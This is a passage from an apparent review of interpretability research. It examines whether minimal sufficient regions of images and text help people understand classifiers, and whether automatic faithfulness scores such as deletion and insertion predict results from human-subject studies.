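Four people is a very small sample, but a gap of about 75 points is unlikely to be due to who happened to take part. The bigger limitation is that the remnants are individual pixels, often scattered, which people would find hard to read whatever the network had responded to. People's accuracy rose with the share of pixels shown, so the smallest version was the hardest to read. Methods that produce connected regions, such as Extremal Perturbation, which uses smooth masks, might do better.

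### Tests on newer models

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that repeats either human-subject experiment with large language models or vision-language models. Some recent papers find small inputs that preserve a model's output, but do not test them with people.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened a worked example in a prompt that asks a language model to translate programming requests into logical expressions. Their program deletes chunks of the example and keeps each deletion only if the model still gives the same expressions for two test requests. Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, it removed an average of 65% of the characters. It tended to remove ordinary prose, and most of the remaining text was labels and logical expressions. The two largest models needed the least text. The program removed 86%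 of the characters for Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) but only 52% for Llama 3.1 (8 billion). These results come from one example text, so they're weak evidence about scale, but they give no sign that larger models need more of the text people would read.

In *Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026), language models rewrote 60 long prompts to between 4% and 25% of their original length. A program rated the resulting outputs as similar in meaning to the originals. The abstract calls some of the shortened prompts "highly legible", but the paper tested legibility by whether other language models could use them, and it leaves studies of human preference to future work. Because the prompts were rewritten rather than cut, they may well be easier to read than the words left over in Feng's study.

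Vision-language models and people still differ in what they can recognise. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether they can combine local cues into a whole. On one set of 60 pictures, two people averaged 67%, while GLM-5V-Turbo, Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5 scored between 18% and 30%. On one type of picture, though, the best model beat the human average by 88% to 71%. The benchmark doesn't use minimal regions, and most of its results concern pictures that people can read and models can't, which is the reverse of the problem here.

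### A bad explanation, or a true report?

An unreadable region could mean that the explanation has failed. Nobody learns anything about Tesla or the model from the word "did". The program found that word by deleting others until it had a question no person would ask, and the model's behaviour on such a question may have little to do with how it handled the original. The same doubt applies to a region that counts as sufficient only because the model gives that answer by default.

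Carter and colleagues argue instead that if a classifier responds to patterns people can't see, a faithful explanation has to show those patterns, however nonsensical they look. A method that favours regions people find sensible would lead users to believe that the classifier works as intended.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns that also hold in new pictures. Their main evidence comes from training new networks on only the 5% remnants. These networks classified remnants of new pictures with 92% to 95% accuracy, about the same as networks trained and tested on full pictures. With randomly chosen pixels, accuracy was only 50% to 54%. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71%, compared with about 77% for the original classifier on complete pictures.

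The original network's answer guided the choice of pixels, so the arrangement of the remaining pixels may encode that answer. If so, the new network could be relying on it rather than on a pattern in the original photograph.

Even if the patterns are real, a network may not have relied on those pixels when it classified the whole picture. Other networks trained on full pictures correctly classified only 26% to 29% of the remnants chosen with one network. Where the pixels lie also depends on the search. On CIFAR-10, a faster search found different sufficient pixels from the slower one and tended to choose pixels near the edges of the picture. Carter and colleagues used the faster search on ImageNet and found pixels concentrated along the borders. They take this as a sign that the classifier relies heavily on backgrounds, but some of the concentration may come from the search.

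The second reading is probably right about the model's sensitivity, but it is less certain to be right about what produced any given answer. It also doesn't support the claim of clarity, because an accurate explanation that nobody can read is still unclear. Such an explanation can still help someone looking for faults, who needs to know that something is wrong before knowing what it is. For example, if 51 scattered pixels are enough for 99% confidence, the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether the image contains an airplane.

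The position of a region is often informative even when its content isn't. Both experiments showed people the remnants without the rest of the input, except that Feng's tasks kept the accompanying paragraph, picture or first sentence. A heatmap, however, is usually laid over the whole picture. In Carter's ImageNet examples, the sufficient pixels for a pizza lay mostly on the plate and the table, those for a panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light were in the sky. Someone who saw only the sky pixels would have no idea what they meant, but if the pixels were marked on the photograph, that person would notice at once that they weren't on the traffic light.

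A small sufficient region can also be a warning sign. Carter and colleagues found that sufficient regions were smaller on average for pictures that the networks misclassified than for those they got right, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified pictures and should have needed more pixels to reach the same threshold. When the researchers randomly hid a fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, the sufficient regions grew. The accuracy of one network, ResNet20, fell from 92.5% to 91.0% on ordinary pictures but rose from 69% to 75% on pictures damaged by noise or blur. Anyone who chose the version with smaller sufficient regions would have chosen the one less robust to this damage.

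The warning is imprecise, though. On CIFAR-10, the average sufficient region for confident answers was under 5% of the picture, so unreadable regions turn up for good answers as well as bad ones. They also don't show what to fix. An engineer who sees that a wolf detector responds to snow can collect photographs of huskies in snow, but has no equivalent fix when the region is 51 scattered pixels. Carter and colleagues instead recommend general measures, such as hiding random pixels or averaging the outputs of several networks.

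## Do people understand a model better when shown minimal sufficient regions?

A person who can read a region may still learn little about the model from it. The fourth premise of the argument for minimal regions is that what people learn carries over to new inputs. Researchers usually test this by asking people to predict the model's behavior. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and predict what the model will do if the input changes in a given way.

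Baer and colleagues call the ability to predict a model a minimal requirement. An explanation that fails in a simple, controlled setting is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

Four research teams have given people tasks like these, using small parts of the input as the explanation. In most of their comparisons, something besides size also changed.

### Guessing the answer from a few words

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treats an explanation as a message. A classifier labels a text, an explainer picks out some of the words, and a reader who sees only those words guesses the classifier's label. The *communication success rate* is the share of texts for which the guess matches the classifier's label.

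In one experiment, two human annotators judged each of 200 film reviews and 200 sentence pairs. Classifiers had labelled each review as positive or negative and each pair by how the second sentence related to the first. The annotators saw the selected words in shuffled order as a word cloud. For the sentence pairs, the cloud came from the first sentence, and the annotators could read the second in full. The classifiers were small recurrent neural networks with attention, a mechanism that weights each word.

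One comparison nearly isolates the effect of length. Two of the classifiers gave many words an attention weight of exactly zero. The annotators saw either every word with a nonzero weight or only the four or five words with the highest weights.

| Texts | Classifier | Success with the top words only | Success with all weighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | A | 89.25% (5 words) | 86.5% (27.2 words on average) |
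| Film reviews | B | 89% (5 words) | 87.75% (12.8 words) |
| Sentence pairs | A | 70% (4 words) | 75.25% (12.9 words) |
| Sentence pairs | B | 68.25% (4 words) | 72.25% (8 words) |

Each percentage is based on 400 judgements, so differences of this size could be due to chance. But the pattern makes sense, because one word such as "wonderful" can show whether a film review is positive, while the relation between two sentences often depends on several words at once.

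The choice of words shown to annotators mattered more than the number of words. In a test on film reviews with a third classifier, annotators always saw five words. They succeeded 89.25% of the time when the words were selected using attention weights and 73.5% of the time when they were selected using the classifier's gradients.

Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer to choose words from which a simple program, trained alongside it, could recover the classifier's label. For film reviews, the explainer used 2.7 words on average, and people recovered the label 96.75% of the time, the best result in the experiment. For sentence pairs, it used 2.8 words on average, from which the program recovered 93.5% of the labels but people recovered only 58%. The explainer and the program had probably developed something like a private code, although Treviso and Martins had tried to prevent this,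 for example by barring the explainer from choosing common function words.

These messages differ from minimal sufficient regions because the test is whether the words are enough for the reader, not for the classifier. An explainer that has access to the classifier's answer could send "wonderful" to mean "positive" even if the classifier relied on other words. To discourage this, Treviso and Martins added a training term that rewards the explainer for reproducing the classifier's internal state.

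The annotators may also have solved the task themselves instead of simulating the classifier. When shown attention-based word clouds for the third classifier, they chose the correct label for 82.75% of the sentence pairs but the label the classifier predicted for only 72%.

Treviso and Martins suggest that shorter explanations might be preferable, mainly because of a test in which a program instead of a person read the explanations. The program's success rose as the explanations got longer, then fell. Treviso and Martins point out that an explanation containing the whole text carries no information about the classifier, since the reader learns about the classifier only from which words were chosen. This is a good argument for leaving some words out, but it doesn't imply that the shortest explanation is best.

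### A series of shrinking regions

Luss and Dhurandhar (2024), in *When Stability Meets Sufficiency*, argue that minimal sufficient explanations are often too sparse for people to understand. Their method, *path-sufficient explanations*, instead shows a series of sufficient regions, each inside the previous one, starting from the whole input and ending with a minimal region. The calculation penalises both large regions and large jumps between steps, so the regions shrink gradually.

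The user study dates from a 2021 version of the work. The researchers sent a survey to about 50 people with quantitative backgrounds, and 37 responded. Each question showed a handwritten digit and explanations from two classifiers, one 99.9% accurate and the other 60.2% accurate. It might say that one classifier had predicted a 6 and the other a 5, and ask which had predicted the 6. Respondents could also answer "cannot tell". Everyone answered ten questions with each kind of explanation:

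| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Series of shrinking sufficient regions | 58.9% |
| LIME | 43.5% |
| One minimal sufficient region, from an earlier method | 41.1% |

Respondents did significantly better with the series than with either alternative. They did no better with the single minimal region than with LIME, which mostly marked the entire digit. These percentages can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing, because "cannot tell" did not count as correct, and every survey question included an explanation.

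The comparison is confounded because the series shows five pictures per classifier instead of one. The series also often ends at a different minimal region from the one the earlier method finds. One respondent, who reported mostly looking at the last picture in each series, got 8 out of 10 with the series and 6 out of 10 with the single regions. The researchers accept that this person may simply have found the last region better. Showing the same final region with and without the earlier steps would have separated the effect of the extra pictures from the effect of a different final region.

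People could also answer some questions without understanding either classifier. In two sample questions, the search found no minimal region for the inaccurate classifier. A respondent who noticed this could identify the accurate classifier and match it to the digit shown. Few people can have relied on this clue, since it was also available with the single regions, where scores were low.

People did not always do best with the explanation they preferred. Thirteen of the 37 said the single minimal region was the most useful explanation, but they answered 41.5% of the questions correctly with it and 60% with the series.

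### Several regions at once

Shitole and colleagues tested a display that shows alternative regions of a picture rather than a single series. Their *structured attention graph* starts with up to three minimal sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each region, the graph shows what is left after removing one patch, then another, along with the classifier's confidence at each step. A branch ends once confidence falls below 40%.

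The task was a form of counterfactual simulation. Participants saw two copies of a picture with different parts hidden and predicted which would get the higher confidence for the original class. The toy bird shows why seeing more than one minimal region might help. Suppose one copy hides the beak and tail, and the other hides the beak and eye. Someone who has seen only the beak and eye highlighted will probably choose the first copy, because it still shows the eye. But the toy model outputs "bird" only for the second copy, where the wing and tail are both visible, and a person who has seen both minimal regions can work this out.

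Sixty engineering students were divided into three groups, each given a different type of explanation. They answered ten questions, first without the explanation and then with it. The average scores with the explanation were 8.6 out of 10 for the graph, 5.4 for I-GOS (a heatmap method from the same university), and 5.3 for Grad-CAM. Guessing would score 5 on average. Students with the graph were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those with heatmaps were about equally confident either way.

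The Oregon State team later reviewed this work in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021). The average score without an explanation was 57%, so the heatmaps seem to have made people slightly worse at answering the questions, though not significantly. The team suggests that a heatmap misled people into focusing on one region. But the questions used only pictures with several minimal regions, which are a minority by the team's count, and the graph would probably have less of an advantage on a picture with only one.

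To find out which parts of the display helped, Shitole and colleagues recruited 40 more students. Half saw only the minimal regions, without the graph of smaller regions below them. The other half saw the full graph but couldn't click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. Both groups scored significantly lower than students with the complete display. Students with the graph but no highlighting still did significantly better than those with heatmaps. The paper gives no such result for the minimal regions alone, so it doesn't establish that they help more than a heatmap.

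The importance of the highlighting makes it unclear what the students learned. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, people using an earlier version of the graph took 140% longer than people with no explanation, which the team counted as a failure. Participants spent much of their time matching patches in the question to those in the graph. After the researchers added arrows pointing to similar regions, accuracy rose from 66% to 86% and response times fell by 30%.

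A participant with the arrows could often find a region close to each option, compare the two confidence values and choose the higher one. The options never appeared in the graph, so participants still had to do some reasoning, but the task partly tested their ability to look up answers. The questions were also about the same picture as the explanation, so the study doesn't show whether people could predict the classifier's output for a different picture.

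### Saying when a region is enough

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) tested how well people could predict a model's output on new inputs. An *anchor* is a rule stating that the model will almost always give a certain output when certain conditions hold. For the review "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if the text contains "not" and "bad", the model will almost always output "positive".

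To test such a rule, a program keeps the words in it and replaces the others with similar words of the same grammatical type. Two measures describe the result:

- *Precision* is the share of altered texts fitting the rule that get the original output. An anchor needs at least 95%.
- *Coverage* is the share of all altered texts that fit the rule. Among rules that are precise enough, the search prefers the one with the highest coverage.

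An anchor is a kind of sufficient region, but its words must be enough in many contexts, instead of against one blank or blurred background. Unlike a bare highlight, it is also a rule that applies only to inputs containing those words. If a new review contains "bad" without "not", a reader knows that an anchor made of both words doesn't apply. If a heatmap highlights the same two words, the reader has to guess whether they matter in the next review.

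Stating the range of inputs a rule covers also makes small size useful, because a rule with fewer conditions usually fits more inputs. In one example, a model answered questions about a photograph of a dog, and the anchor for the answer "dog" was the single word "What". The model gave that answer even to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" People in the study by Feng and colleagues learned almost nothing from a question reduced to one word, but one word presented as a rule can reveal a serious fault in the model.

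The user study had 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They predicted whether a model would label someone as earning over $50,000, whether a model would predict that a released prisoner would be rearrested, and how a model would answer questions about two photographs. Each student saw anchors for some tasks and LIME explanations for others. They were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The LIME explanations had up to five weighted terms and the anchors had one to five conditions, so the two were comparable in size.

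The table shows the results after one explanation. The last column is the product of the two reported percentages, which is approximately the share of all questions that people answered correctly.

| Task | Explanation | Questions answered | Correct when answered | Correct out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% |
| Income | Anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 43% |
| Rearrest | LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% |
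| Rearrest | Anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% |
| Photograph 1 | LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% | 41% |
| Photograph 1 | Anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% | 30% |
| Photograph 2 | LIME | 54.2% | 76.3% | 41% |
| Photograph 2 | Anchor | 27.3% | 98.9% | 27% |

Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise the fourth column. They argue that people who are confident about a model but often wrong hardly understand it. By that standard, anchors did far better than LIME on three of the four tasks and about equally well on the other. But LIME did better on every task in the last column. Anchors mainly helped people avoid wrong predictions, partly by leading them to make fewer predictions.

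The choice of measure could therefore change which explanation looks better. Suppose participants had guessed instead of choosing "I don't know", and half of these guesses had been right, as expected with two equally common outputs. On income, people with anchors would have been right about 72% of the time and people with LIME 66%. On rearrest, people with anchors would have been right 62% of the time and people with LIME 77%. The original measure seems more relevant for a doctor who can ignore a model's advice when unsure, but someone who has to make a prediction every time might be better off with LIME.

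Seeing a second anchor raised the share of questions that people answered from 43.1% to 62.3% on income and from 24.6% to 45.4% on rearrest. Their accuracy on the questions they answered fell to 87.4% on income and stayed high, at 95.8%, on rearrest. A second LIME explanation raised accuracy to 89.9% on income but lowered it from 98.1% to 72.9% on rearrest. People may have applied LIME's weights for one prisoner to others for whom they didn't hold.

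After seeing one explanation, people also took 37% to 67% less time per prediction with anchors than with LIME, perhaps because they could quickly see when a rule didn't apply. LIME requires people to add up positive and negative weights, so some of the benefit may come from anchors' simpler format rather than from stating when the rule applies. A fairer test would show people the same conditions with and without the "if" and "then".

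Anchors can be long. When a model gave one person a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions, including age, race, marital status and occupation, so it applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues say LIME may be preferable in such cases because it at least shows which features raise or lower the prediction.

It is also unclear how to state a range for image regions. Anyone can check whether a text contains "not" and "bad", but it is much harder to tell whether another photograph contains "the same" patch of a beagle's face. The image version of anchors keeps the chosen patches and covers the rest with a different picture. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations can't be compared across images. The photograph tasks in their user study used words from the questions as anchors, so the study provides no evidence about image regions.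 The nearest test is by Shitole and colleagues, who showed some students only the minimal regions, which they describe as similar in spirit to anchors. Those students did worse than the ones who saw the complete graph.

### How much of the benefit comes from size

People don't seem to benefit from small size itself. In the digit survey, single minimal regions scored slightly below LIME, which marked far more of each digit. Shortening the word clouds raised scores by at most three percentage points on film reviews and lowered them by four or five on sentence pairs. Anchors led to far fewer confident mistakes than LIME did, although the two kinds of explanation were about the same length.

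Smaller explanations do seem to save people time. Students who saw only the minimal regions answered faster than those who saw the graph, and people with the complete graph took about 70% longer than people with heatmaps. This fits the earlier experiments with rules about aliens, in which extra lines slowed people down more reliably than they caused mistakes.

The larger gains in accuracy came with additional information. People did better with a series than with one minimal region, and better with alternatives and their confidence values than with the minimal regions alone. On the income task, confident wrong predictions made up about 28% of all answers with LIME and none with one anchor, which states the range it applies to. But people also made fewer correct predictions with the anchor. The tasks differ too much to say which addition helps most, and the graph's large advantage probably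 comes partly from people looking up answers.

Prediction studies from 2026 address related questions but don't separate the effect of size from the effect of these additions. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares the two formats that differed in the anchors study. It asks people to predict a model's output and to change one attribute so that the output changes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) studies written explanations instead of highlighted inputs. People in its user study predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without the model's own explanation of its first answer. The same comparison would also work for a minimal region shown at several sizes.

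## Do automatic scores agree with user results when both are measured?

A few studies have both scored heatmaps automatically and tested people using the same kinds of heatmap. None of the automatic scores consistently predicts how well people do. But most of these studies compared only three to six attribution methods, too few to detect a moderate relationship.

A search found no study that compared people's performance with the size of the smallest sufficient region. Nobody seems to have tested Dabkowski and Gal's score this way, for example. The closest tests either use deletion and insertion scores, which reward small regions less directly, or measure how well people do with a method that searches for sufficient regions.

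Some of the studies measured how well people performed a task, such as predicting a classifier's answers, while others asked them to rate explanations. People sometimes prefer the explanation that helps them less, so a score that predicts ratings may not predict performance.

### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin and colleagues ran the largest of the performance studies. They recruited 1,150 people online and kept 723 after screening. Each person went through the same steps:

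1. Study five pictures, each with the classifier's answer and, in most groups, a heatmap.
2. Predict the classifier's answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps.
3. Repeat both steps twice with other pictures.

Leaving the heatmaps out of the test matters because participants could otherwise get the answer from a heatmap without learning how the classifier works. They could still see the training pictures during the test, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

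There were three scenarios:

- *Husky or wolf.* The classifier, GoogLeNet, relied on the background, as in the original husky experiment. It was wrong about half the pictures shown, so a person who simply named the animal would score 50%.
- *Leaves.* The classifier told apart the two hard-to-distinguish leaf families.
- *Foxes.* ResNet50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Again, it was wrong about half the pictures.

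Each scenario had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heatmaps, each from a different method, and one saw none. The last group saw a *placebo explanation*, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. The placebo was a map of the visually striking parts of the picture.

Four of the six methods start from the classifier's gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. Saliency displays the gradients directly. SmoothGrad averages them over many slightly noisy copies of the picture, Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank picture to the real one, and Gradient × Input multiplies them by the pixel values. The other two methods are Occlusion and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses the network's last layer of image features, so its heatmaps are coarse and smooth.

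The table gives each method's usefulness ratio, combined over the three rounds (1 means no benefit). An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| What participants saw | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
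| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps can help people predict a classifier's answers. In the last husky round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84% of the answers, compared with 63% for people who had trained without heatmaps. But no method helped with the foxes, and the best method varied by scenario. Grad-CAM had the highest usefulness for huskies and the lowest for foxes, while Saliency tied for last on huskies and for first on leaves.

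The researchers suggest that no single level of detail is best for every model, because the best level depends on the size of the features the classifier uses. A coarse heatmap can show that a classifier responds to a large patch of snow, but it blurs the fine veins and edges of a leaf.

*A Human-Centric Assessment of the Usefulness of Attribution Methods in Computer Vision* (Rim, Shaker and colleagues, 2024) has since also assessed heatmap methods by their usefulness to people.

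### The deletion score and usefulness

Colin and colleagues compared usefulness to users with the deletion score, where lower is better, and describe the relationship as weak and possibly negative. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful on the husky and leaf tasks. The insertion score and a third faithfulness score did not predict usefulness any better.

They conclude from this that too much focus on faithfulness seems to reduce usefulness. The results don't establish that causal link. Fine, scattered heatmaps could plausibly do well on deletion because removing scattered pixels breaks up the whole picture, while people find the same heatmaps hard to read. Deletion scores and usefulness could then move in opposite directions even though faithfulness itself doesn't make explanations less useful.

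There is also a problem of numbers. Suppose a researcher has one score and one usefulness value for each of *n* methods. For a correlation to be significant at the 5% level, it has to exceed

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the critical value from Student's t-distribution. With six methods, t is 2.776 and the correlation has to exceed 0.81. A study that finds a correlation of exactly 0 is therefore compatible with true values from about −0.81 to 0.81.

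If the true correlation were 0.5, which would make a score moderately informative, a study of six methods would find a significant result only about one time in six. With a true correlation of 0.8, it would do so about half the time. Such a study can still count against a nearly perfect relationship, because a true correlation of 0.95 would show up about nine times out of ten. (These figures treat the methods as a random sample from a larger population, which they are not.)

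The usefulness values further weaken the test. On leaves, five of the six methods fall between 1.10 and 1.13. With about 30 people per group, differences that small could easily be chance, so no score can be expected to predict them. With the foxes, no method was useful. The husky scenario is the only one where the methods differed enough to test whether a score predicts usefulness.

Pooling all three scenarios gives 18 points and lowers the threshold to about 0.47, but the points aren't independent because the same six methods appear three times. The scenarios also differ in many ways unrelated to the methods.

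### Two measures that did follow usefulness

Two other automatic measures did better, at least in the husky scenario. One was heatmap complexity, which Colin and colleagues estimated from the file size of each heatmap compressed as a JPEG, since simpler patterns compress to smaller files. For huskies, complexity had a strong negative correlation with usefulness, and the simplest heatmaps were the most useful. The leaf results were inconclusive.

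The husky result offers some support for the idea that people benefit from having less to take in. It favours simple shapes but gives little evidence that smaller regions are better, because one large, smooth blob compresses better than fifty scattered pixels that cover far less of the picture.

The other measure was *perceptual similarity*. For each method, the researchers cut out the patches it marked as most important in pictures of each class. They compared the two classes' patches using a program that approximates human judgements of similarity. They report that methods were less useful when the patches from the two classes looked more alike.

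Calculated from the paper's values for the six methods, the correlation between similarity and usefulness is −0.97 for huskies, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes. Only the husky correlation exceeds the 0.81 threshold in magnitude, but all three are negative, as expected. This makes perceptual similarity the most promising automatic predictor in the study.

Colin and colleagues explain the result by saying that a heatmap shows people *where* to look but not *what* to look for. If a heatmap marks the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, their width or something else. Snow and grass look so different that seeing where the classifier responds is nearly enough to tell what it responds to.

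They also suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above some level of similarity, which would explain the fox results. The leaf results don't fit a clean cutoff. Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.41 on leaves, as high as any method had on foxes, yet it helped people significantly. The researchers also arrived at this measure while trying to explain their own results, so it needs a test on new data.

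Using a minimal region doesn't solve the problem of perceptual similarity. A tight crop of a fox's ear may be sufficient for the classifier but leave a person with no idea how it differs from the other fox's ear. The crop may even remove context that would have helped.

### Deletion and insertion in a direct test

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the comparison of rankings proposed in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. The study analysed results from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, who each saw heatmaps from one of three methods: Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that mostly highlights edges. The classifier was again ResNet50.

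For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three pictures with their heatmaps and estimated what percentage of that class's pictures the classifier got right. They also predicted whether it would classify each of six more pictures correctly.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
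| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |

People estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other methods. The deletion score ranked Guided Backpropagation first. The insertion score ranked Grad-CAM first, but this is weak evidence for the insertion score, because a random ranking of three methods would also put the best one first a third of the time. With only three methods, the correlation between a score and user results would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant.

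Grad-CAM may also have had an advantage in presentation because its heatmaps lay over a clearly visible picture. LIME's picture was faint, and Guided Backpropagation had no picture behind it. Everyone could see the originals above the heatmaps, but people using Grad-CAM didn't have to match the heatmap to the original themselves.

Kares and colleagues also checked, within each method, whether people made better accuracy estimates for the classes whose heatmaps had better scores. A deletion score better by 0.05 went with an estimate about 2.2 percentage points closer to the truth in the Guided Backpropagation group and about 1.2 points closer in the LIME group. The Grad-CAM group showed no significant relationship. Better insertion scores went with worse estimates in the LIME group and had no significant relationship with estimates in the other two groups.

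The deletion result is the best positive evidence that a score of this family can predict people's performance, but it is less reliable than you would expect from the number of participants. Everybody judged the same 12 classes, so each method provided only 12 different values of each score. The statistical model accounted for differences in people's ability at the task, but not for how easy each class was. If certain classes were easy for other reasons and also happened to have good deletion scores, the analysis would show a relationship that had nothing to do with the heatmaps.

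A group without heatmaps would have helped to check this. It would also have shown whether any of the three methods was useful at all.

The result doesn't contradict the ranking of the methods, because a score can rank heatmaps correctly within each method and still compare methods wrongly. Chen and colleagues compared LiMA with other methods partly by deletion score. Even if deletion scores can separate good LiMA heatmaps from bad ones, a better average score than another method's doesn't show that LiMA would help people more.

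### Did concentrated heatmaps help?

Kares and colleagues also measured how concentrated each heatmap was, which is close to testing whether a smaller marked area helps. They used entropy and sparseness, and treated low values of both as concise. They report that concise heatmaps mostly went with worse estimates, and warn that developers may have to choose between concise heatmaps and understanding.

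They may have read one of the scales backwards. Guided Backpropagation is the most concise of the three methods by entropy and Grad-CAM the least, but sparseness gives exactly the opposite order. Quantus, the software they used, normally calculates sparseness as a Gini index, which is *high* when a few pixels hold most of the weight.

If that is what happened here, the measures largely agree and the finding changes:

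- With Guided Backpropagation, more concentrated heatmaps went with better estimates on both measures.
- With LIME, they went with better estimates by sparseness, and entropy showed no significant relationship.
- With Grad-CAM, they went with worse estimates by entropy, and sparseness pointed the same way without being significant.

On this reading, concentration helps with some kinds of heatmap and hurts with others, though the caveat about 12 classes applies here too. A concentrated heatmap does not necessarily mark a sufficient region, so even if concentration always helped, that would support only part of the argument for minimal regions.

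### Giving people and a classifier the same pixels

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, tested people and a classifier on the same fragments of photographs. They used ten photographs of happy or angry faces and showed only the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest, in ten steps from 5% to 60% of the picture. At each step, 62 people recruited online chose "happy", "angry" or "I don't know".

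The classifier's results are close to a minimal-region score, because a heatmap does well if a few of its pixels are enough for a correct answer. The comparison covered plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which traces the output back through the network one layer at a time.

People did best with Guided Backpropagation and worst with plain gradients, and the gap was largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The classifier's results gave no stable ranking, and at some sizes it did best with plain gradients. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that scores calculated without people don't represent what makes an explanation useful to them.

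The classifier was poor, however. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), a longer account of the experiment by Biessmann and Refiano, reports that it classified 59% of the dataset's 114 happy and angry faces correctly. Always answering "happy" would have been right 61% of the time, since 69 of the faces were happy. Users can therefore learn little from the classifier's heatmaps about how to recognise an emotion.

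The automatic evaluation also used a small sample of ten face photographs, so one changed answer moves the classifier's accuracy by ten percentage points. The researchers partly avoided this by ranking the methods on the classifier's confidence in the right answer, but those rankings still come from only ten photographs. The instability may come from the small sample and the weak classifier, and a more reliable score might have agreed more closely with the user results.

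Another difficulty is that participants named the emotion and did not have to predict the classifier's output. The experiment therefore shows which heatmaps leave a face recognisable, and people may find it easier to recognise a face from its edges. It doesn't show which method would help someone understand the classifier.

Biessmann and Refiano also found that people gave the same wrong answers as the classifier more often with Guided Backpropagation, and they took this as a sign that intuitive explanations lead people to copy a model's mistakes. A simpler explanation is that people using plain gradients chose "I don't know" far more often, so they gave fewer answers and therefore fewer wrong ones. Because there were only two emotions to choose from, every wrong answer on a picture the classifier got wrong matched the classifier's.

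### Judging whether the classifier is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) used a task closer to everyday work with a model. Its 320 lay participants saw a picture with the label and confidence given by the classifier ResNet-34, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap or other explanation. Half the participants judged ImageNet pictures of all kinds, and the rest judged pictures of dog breeds.

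One method was the version of Extremal Perturbation that searches for sufficient regions. As a placebo, the study used a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object without any information about the classifier. Another group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that the classifier represented most similarly to the picture being classified.

| What users saw besides the label and confidence | Correct, ImageNet | Correct, dog breeds |
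|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Placebo heatmap | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap didn't differ significantly. On dog images, people using Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse, by about five points, than people who saw only the confidence. With roughly 32 people per group, that difference is only about 1.8 times its standard error, so its size is quite uncertain.

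The mix of pictures may explain part of the drop. The researchers used equal numbers of correctly labelled pictures, wrongly labelled pictures and pictures altered to fool the classifier, so two thirds of the labels were wrong. A person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored with dogs. Nguyen and colleagues found that people given explanations other than the placebo tended to accept more labels, which lowers scores when most labels are wrong.

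The researchers also recalculated the results for unaltered pictures in the proportions found in the original datasets. On ImageNet, automatically accepting labels whenever the classifier's confidence passed a threshold gave 80.8% correct decisions. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw heatmaps did two to four percentage points better. People with placebo heatmaps improved too, so the gain can't all come from information about the classifier. On the dog images, people with heatmaps did worse than the automatic rule, which was right 81.1% of the time.

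The Extremal Perturbation result comes closest in these studies to testing sufficient regions on a practical task. It shows that a method can search for regions that preserve a classifier's confidence and still fail to help people. We can't conclude that the regions were too small, because participants saw only a single heatmap, which added together the best masks at 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the picture, and never a larger or smaller version.

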